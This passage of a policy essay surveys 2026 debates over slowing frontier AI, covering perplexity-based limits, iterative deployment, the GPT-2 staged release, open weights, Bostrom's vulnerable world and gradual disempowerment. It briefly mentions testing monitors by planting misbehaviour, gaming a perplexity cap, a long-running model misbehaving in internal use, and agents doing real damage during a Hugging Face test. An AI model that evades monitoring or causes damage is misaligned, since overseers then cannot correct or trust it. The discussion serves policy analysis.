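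In July, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July, including senior executives. An earlier copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories see unreleased models and would themselves lose something in a slowdown, so their concern deserves some weight. But they asked the US government to help build the tools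 for slowing down, which leaves open when anyone should use them.

In September, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have, so that others could verify its promises. He also called for democratic countries to coordinate the pace of development and for the United States to seek an understanding with China.

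*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without people), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

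Anthropic's own first steps were small. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and to protect the weights from theft. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this wait almost laughably short. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei does call the rule an experiment and a "first small step", but 84 days is far less than the extra year or two that he thinks alignment research needs.

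A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published the OpenAI essay that uses human empowerment to argue both for continuing to build AI and for limiting superintelligence. A developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

They want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. A developer could test this by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often its monitors catch it. Constantin notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

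### Perplexity as a speed limit

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually came next at position i, then over N positions:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better for both.

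OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that later techniques mainly put it to use. He suggests that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

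He also published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that their loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before and falls by about 14 per cent a year now. Any fixed limit would therefore take effect much sooner than the older trend suggested.

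Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. He added that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

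OpenAI's data support the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the company's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of it.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine gaming such a limit with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came up, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit would help somewhat as one of several measures.

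Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. These models improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, a two-year cap on perplexity improvements would still allow about one year's worth of progress. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, and developers who could no longer improve perplexity would probably work harder on everything else.

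### No finish line

If the interim period lasts until somebody solves alignment, it may never end, because alignment is not a single problem with a recognisable solution, and each new generation of models may fail in new ways. Solving alignment was the first of two steps in Altman's 2025 essay. By November 2026, he and Brockman no longer thought that would be enough. They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

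The best reply is to require safety tests for each model instead of waiting until every risk is resolved. Regulators already certify new types of aircraft this way, although nobody has solved flight safety. On this view, a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough for a particular kind of release, and monitorability could be one of the conditions. The delay for each model could then be limited, even if safety research never ends.

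Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and each crash did only local damage. Amodei concedes that the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules than the ones he proposed in June. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that even Amodei's November position is cautious enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts, but does not show, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

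Limits that evolve can instead be too loose. The education blogger Stephen Downes read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since its developers could keep raising them. Whether he is right depends on who sets the tests. The limits will not restrain developers who can lower the standard when a model fails. But if the standard is impossible to meet, the interim period becomes permanent.

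### Slower development and later access

Even a successful slowdown would not lead to wide distribution, because somebody would still have to decide who gets the more capable system once it exists. The 14-day rule and a limit on perplexity both leave that decision open.

Amodei's June proposal comes closest to a two-step plan because it directly addresses release. A model that passed the tests could be released to the public, and the government could not use its power under the proposal to block it for reasons unrelated to the four risks. But the proposal would not require Anthropic to sell the model widely or at a price most people could afford. Competition normally gives companies a strong reason to do both. That reason may be weaker for a system that can automate AI research, since its owner might gain more by keeping it for itself.

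Altman and Brockman do offer one link between the two steps. If the limit on superintelligence can rise as people become more capable, then giving people AI that is already safe enough would help prepare them for the next system. Augmentation would then be part of the interim period as well as its goal. But the limit is relative to people's capability, and perplexity measures only the machine's. Deciding whether to raise the limit would also require measuring people's capability, including how well they supervise AI with AI's help.

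## The case for releasing widely from the start

Some people who want AI in nearly everyone's hands think an interim period would be a mistake even if it ended on time. They have three main reasons:

- People discover most of a technology's dangers by using it, so a restriction delays the discovery.
- A large number of independent users can keep the developer, and each other, in check.
- A society that is safe only while most people lack a capability is fragile, because sooner or later they will get it.

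These reasons call for different levels of access. A developer can learn from how people use a hosted service, but users who want to act as a check on the developer may need the model's weights, because the developer controls the service.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a system, watches what people do with it, and uses the results to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. In that case, it could learn little from weaker systems, and would do best to treat them with "outsized caution" as practice. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, so experience with each one helps with the next. Regular releases also give society time to adapt.

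In July 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models inside the labs were not far ahead of those people could use for free. She said this benefited the public by giving people an intuitive sense of the technology's capabilities and risks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Simple arithmetic supports OpenAI's approach. Suppose a model has a fault that shows up in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If a million people then use the model once a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day. Also, if a developer improves a system in private for two years before releasing it, everyone has to adapt to two years of progress at once.

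*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a 2026 case at OpenAI involving a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of work, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That seems right, but the failures came to light without a public release, so the episode supports starting with a small group of users at least as much as starting with everyone.

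OpenAI has also never promised to release everything. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In its 2025 account, it added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release what the AI has made instead of the AI itself. So iterative deployment makes wide release the default but allows an interim period.

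### The GPT-2 release of 2019

GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, was OpenAI's first well-known staged release. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February, but OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. The company first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then the larger ones over nine months.

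| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper, but no training code or training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and access to the larger two for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

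*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

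Machine-written text proved difficult to detect. OpenAI's program caught about 95 per cent of the full GPT-2 model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

OpenAI also watched online forums for misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were writing code for it. Most of them had little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to the media attention after the February announcement. Skilled criminals and governments would have been much harder to observe.

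By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter replication before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that delaying release only works if the model is hard to copy. By November, larger language models than GPT-2 were public, so withholding it any longer would have achieved little.

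Critics disagreed about what OpenAI had done wrong. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it, so he thought the best defence against deceptive technologies was to make their power widely known. Even for a dangerous deceptive technology, he would accept only a short delay before release, with a fixed end date.

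The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had given access to journalists but not academics, and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment of them. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor fixes it. No vendor can fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. The same objection applies to any delay during which nobody has a specific task to finish.

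Jeremy Howard, a researcher who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was undecided about the delay in releasing GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that a competent group could reproduce the model for about $100,000, so the delay would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. But a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that much, while many of the small organisations trying to counter it could not.

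In its 2025 account, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of the excessive caution it had since abandoned. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had helped plan the release and replied that it had been iterative deployment all along, in which OpenAI shared lessons at each step. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

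The lack of visible misuse can't show who was right, because the model may have been harmless or the precaution may have worked. The episode does show that a developer can lift a restriction within a year and learn something in the meantime. OpenAI learned partly from partners who studied models the public didn't have, and partly from watching how the public used the smaller ones.

### When the first failure is too large

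Learning from use depends on failures being small enough to survive and correct. A fault that appears ten times on the first day does little harm if it produces ten bad recipes, but if one of those ten conversations helps somebody start an epidemic, the developer learns about the fault too late. Formal models of learning by doing make this trade-off between learning and harm more precise.

Iterative deployment also depends on small steps between models. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that it works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026, which somewhat supports his doubt. More frequent releases could keep each step small, but people would then have less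 time to adapt to each one.

Some harms are also hard to learn from because they are slow and have many causes. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the accident to the manufacturer. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, even though billions of people have used it for years. Altman's example of misalignment is the feed that keeps people scrolling, which companies released widely and then did not fix.

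Defenders of early release can reply that tests should screen for the few failures that would be catastrophic, and that use can reveal the rest. This is sensible, but it means some models should wait until the tests are done. Zhang's distinction between deceptive and destructive technologies supports the same conclusion. He wanted GPT-2 released even though it could deceive people, but he thought destructive technologies should never be easily accessible. A model that can guide someone through making a virus is closer to the destructive kind.

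### Many users as a check on power

Howard (2023) wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to a white paper by a group that included researchers at OpenAI and Google. The group proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to build or release them. Howard argued that these measures would make society less safe if AI became as powerful as its developers expected.

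He began by observing that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen won't. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service, such as a chatbot with safeguards. People inside the company that built the model still have full access, and can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one faster.

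If only some people have full access to a model, everyone who wants money or power has a strong reason to get it too. A large company or a government can spend the roughly $100 million Howard thought a leading model cost at the time. Criminals can steal the weights or bribe someone who has them, and ambitious people can seek jobs that would give them control of the weights. The rich and the unscrupulous end up with the full model, while the people who might have used it to defend themselves don't have it. Howard thought such large differences in power had historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

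He preferred to give everyone the full model because he thought most people would use it to create and protect. He wanted the law to regulate dangerous uses instead of development, and to require anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. His argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, so advocates of an interim period can't answer it by pointing out how dangerous the technology is.

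Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Altman, by contrast, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He still called democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward" and warned that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin, as The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) reports.

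Altman presented wide access as a trade. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong in exchange for "not having one thing go mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control. He also said that people need agency and power as well as tools and wealth. But he called for urgent safeguards and suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

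The trade is a good one only if the harms from wide access stay fairly small. Suppose a billion people have a system, one in a million of them tries to cause a catastrophe with it, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. That makes 1,000 attempts and about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Now suppose only five organisations have the system, and each has a 2 per cent chance of using it to seize lasting control. The total risk is again about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two camps can't settle the matter on principle. Which approach is riskier depends on how good the defences against misuse are and how well the five organisations are overseen.

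More users don't help much if attack is far easier than defence. A million people with the best AI could find and repair many security flaws in their own software, but they could not produce a vaccine in a week. Howard's answer was to protect the physical bottlenecks. If a desktop DNA printer can make a dangerous virus, securing every such printer is a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than policing every computer.

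Howard's claim that attackers will get the model anyway is also truer of some attackers than others. A government can train its own model, and a criminal gang might steal one. A lone extremist can do neither, so a restriction stops the people with the fewest resources, at least until the price of training one falls. In 2019, Howard thought the most serious threats would come from people with money. That was plausible for election propaganda, but with biological weapons, one poor and angry person may be enough to pose a serious threat.

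The type of access also matters. Altman said that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. They can compare its answers with a rival's, complain in public, or stop using it. But OpenAI still controls the service, and its employees may have stronger models that the public has never seen. By Howard's standard, a hosted chatbot leaves most of the gap in power in place. One of the more serious objections to an interim period is that somebody could use this gap to take over a government.

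### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should make society better at withstanding harm and reject non-proliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI.

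Supporters of wide release give the example of a fraudster who wants to trick a company's employee by e-mail. The fraudster asks a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the model can't tell whether the message is for marketing or fraud. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block many honest users or miss the fraudster. E-mail filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences because they work no matter who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to check who buys the materials.

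AI can strengthen these defences. A software company can use it to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them, and the company has better access to its own systems than an outsider does. If developers make their models useless for finding flaws, defenders lose this help, but determined attackers can still train their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, expect that controls on who can have AI would have to become increasingly intrusive as costs fall. They add that if many services depend on a handful of permitted models, a flaw in one model affects them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Windows. A society that relied on keeping the models scarce would have few other defenses if one leaked.

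Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures for resilience into four groups:

- **General strength:** protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Capacity:** more technical experts in government, more research on risks, and transparency rules for developers.
- **Specific defences:** early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
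- **Spreading AI itself:** open models, competition, and a variety of regulators.

They expect the measures in the first three groups to help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that spreading AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course. This is a much weaker claim than saying every model should be open immediately.

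They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expect organisations to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a badly misaligned system would fail early. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens this argument, because the agents did real damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work.

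In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's dangers justify giving governments unusual powers. They point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years. It was free to download, and defenders made it one of their main tools. They concede that such transitions can be painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and schools, hospitals and power grids may now be in similar danger.

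They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Governments that want a longer delay would have to control open models, and then perhaps research and researchers, and they might not give up those powers later. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release before co-founding Anthropic, has a similar fear. He calls policy "a ratchet" and says governments never return the powers they receive (quoted in Willison, 2024).

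This brings Narayanan and Kapoor quite close to Toner, who also wanted society to use a short buffer to prepare. Their main difficulty is that resilience needs many agencies, companies and legislatures to act, and they describe the US government's record so far as underwhelming. If hospitals need years to secure their computers and open models catch up in months, patients will be exposed under either policy. A restriction would then shorten the exposure only a little, and wide release isn't made safe merely because resilience would be a good idea. Advocates of early release can answer that governments rarely prepare for a danger they haven't seen, as Howard also noted in 2019.

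### Defensive acceleration

In a November 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed shifting the balance towards defence by speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. His examples included better indoor air filtering, early detection of epidemics and software with mathematical proofs of its security. He called the approach d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He preferred defences that do not need a central authority to decide who is good and who is bad, since such an authority can abuse its position.

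If d/acc succeeded, wide distribution would become safer without an interim period. However, Buterin recognised that dangerous AI might arrive before the defences were ready. In a January 2025 follow-up, he favoured legal liability as the first line of protection. If something stronger proved necessary, he allowed that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time.

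One way to do this would be to build industrial AI chips that need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could stop the others and carry on alone. Buterin's exception therefore avoids Howard's main objection to restricted access, because no group would keep a privileged position during the slowdown. But the slowdown would stop a lot of useful AI, and it would still rely on three central bodies, though they could only pause the chips, not direct them.

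### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, these arguments became a political dispute in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such models.

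On 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own models or depending on one supplier, and that competition spreads the gains. They admit that developers lose control of weights they publish, but think closed models have dangers too, since outsiders may not notice when one fails. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

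Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published three days later, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would do little against misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He agreed that open models widen access and increase competition, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping companies from copying American models by training on their outputs at industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

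He disagreed with the letter about defence. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but defending against it would take years even if everything went well.

Both sides had money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that become more valuable when models are cheap, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. But their disagreement was narrower than the accusations suggested, and was mostly about whether evidence of danger has to come from harm that has already happened or can come from tests before release. Brundage had worried about this same burden of proof.

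Waiting for demonstrated harm is especially risky with open weights, because the developer can't pause access and fix the problems the way OpenAI did with its long-running model. But if a developer can withdraw a model, it can also take it away from its critics. Wide release from the start therefore can't fully provide both a safe way to learn and a strong check on the developer, at least not with the same model at the same time. One compromise is to move from a hosted service to open weights in steps, though that is already a kind of interim period.

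## The case against ever distributing the most capable systems widely

Supporters of an interim period and supporters of immediate release disagree about timing, but both want the most capable systems to reach nearly everyone eventually. Other people doubt that goal. Some abilities may always be too destructive for billions of people to have. AI may also become so capable that its users contribute nothing, so access would no longer augment them. And there may be safer ways to make people more capable. These claims are independent, since a harmless system could still leave its user with nothing to do, and a system that people direct closely could still help one of them start an epidemic.

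### Abilities that may never be safe in billions of hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", imagines a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them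 why, and every explanation would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. After losing a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

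- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

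A weapon doesn't have to be as easy to make as a bomb built from a battery and some glass to threaten civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a virus that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. An AI model that guides novices through such work increases the number of teams that could succeed, even though it doesn't make the virus deadlier.

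Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. That is at least 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number would help little, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that 8,000 are enough is 78 per cent, and the chance that 4,000 are enough is 72 per cent. By the same arithmetic, giving a dangerous system to half the world instead of all of it would hardly reduce the risk, whereas giving it only to a few thousand vetted people would reduce it a great deal.

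If a black ball were already in circulation, Bostrom thinks society would need extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The world would also need strong global governance, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could expose all the others. Bostrom admits that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

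Supporters of wide access can use much of this analysis. In the easy nukes case, secrecy fails because other people rediscover the method. A developer that refused to distribute a dangerous model would have the same problem once open models caught up, and keeping the model's dangerous abilities scarce after that would take something like the surveillance Bostrom describes. Bostrom also says a vulnerability closes once people can afford a good enough defence. If clean indoor air and fast vaccines made engineered viruses manageable, an ability that was too dangerous in 2026 could become safe to share. Never distributing a system is justified only where no adequate defence is possible, as Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear explosions.

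Even then, the restriction need not cover a whole AI system. To reduce the danger from biology, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies sell synthetic DNA as a service, rather than letting people own the machines that make it. A hosted AI system could similarly help nearly everyone with nearly everything while refusing to help design viruses. "Eventually" would then mean wide access up to a capability limit, and developers would never publish the weights of models above it. But it is hard to remove one ability from a general system, because a model with enough knowledge of viruses to design a vaccine probably also has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

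### When the person only approves

Bostrom also describes a vulnerability in which many people each gain a little from an action that does slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe even if none of them are malicious. Replacing people with AI could work like this, since each employer saves money and no single replacement has much effect on society. Vetting users wouldn't help, because ordinary users would be causing the problem.

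The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how quickly AI is becoming able to replace people. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly through freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

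In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November, and gives about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure automation of the freelancer's job, but the client may gain from that automation. A shop owner who can't pay $633 for a product design might get one from an agent for much less, and would still decide what to ask for and whether to use it. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so somebody has always specified the task in advance. And it compares an agent with a professional, not with a professional who uses the agent, so it can't show when people stop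 adding anything to the agent's work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. Among other weaknesses, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, so people still had something to contribute. But a sixteenfold rise in 13 months on the freelance projects suggests this could change soon.

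People may also lose their role in the work before AI is better than they are at all of it. Suppose someone supervises ten agents, and each completes one average project from the index every day. In an eight-hour day, the supervisor has 48 minutes to check each project, which would have taken a professional almost 29 hours. They can reject an obvious failure, but for most decisions they only approve what the agent chose. By the definition of augmentation used here, they are no longer directing much of the work.

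*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry from one job to society as a whole. Like Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, it starts from the fact that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues add culture, which has depended on people to make it and pass it on. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each role, anyone who keeps people involved loses out to competitors who don't, so people can lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Losses in one area also spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws that protect them and on persuading the public that the change is good.

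Drago and Laine hoped that AI in people's own hands would help them keep their influence. Kulveit doubts that personal AI would be enough. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), he imagines that everyone has an AI that faithfully serves their interests. Companies and governments would have AI too, and could spend far more on running it. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A cheap AI model may have no such chance against the best model running with far more computing power.

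Giving everyone equally capable AI wouldn't remove the imbalance either. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI that share information and pursue one plan, while thousands of citizens' AI systems serve people who want different things. Kulveit still thinks personal AI is better than none, but he wants it in addition to institutions, especially a state that aims to empower its citizens.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, offers the best reply. Even if human labour becomes worthless, people will own the companies and machines by default. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People would also remain the customers for the culture AI produces. Above all, a leader with a truthful AI adviser would hear about the approaching loss of control in time to act. The notes estimate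 that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

This is fairly persuasive about presidents and chief executives, but less so about everyone else. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people own significant capital. A person with no savings and no valuable labour would have to rely on a vote, and on the owners of capital continuing to respect it. So the reply mostly addresses the fear that all people will lose power, and most people still could.

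Neither version is a good reason to deny the public a system that companies and governments already use, because doing so would widen the gap Kulveit describes. If his argument holds, it is a reason to limit what anyone may build or use, or to protect people's influence through voting, taxes and shared ownership. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A capability limit that applied to everyone would end that progress. OpenAI has proposed limits set relative to people, which could do this if developers kept to them.

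Without such a limit, wide access could continue, but its purpose would change. Someone who asks an AI system to run their finances and approves everything it does may become much richer without becoming more capable. They might get nearly the same benefits from a well-run pension fund that used the system for them. Supporters of wide access can still answer that choosing one's own goals matters even when a machine does all the work, and that a person can dismiss their own system more easily than a fund. This argument for access is based on liberty and no longer depends on augmentation.

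### Powerful tools without autonomous general systems

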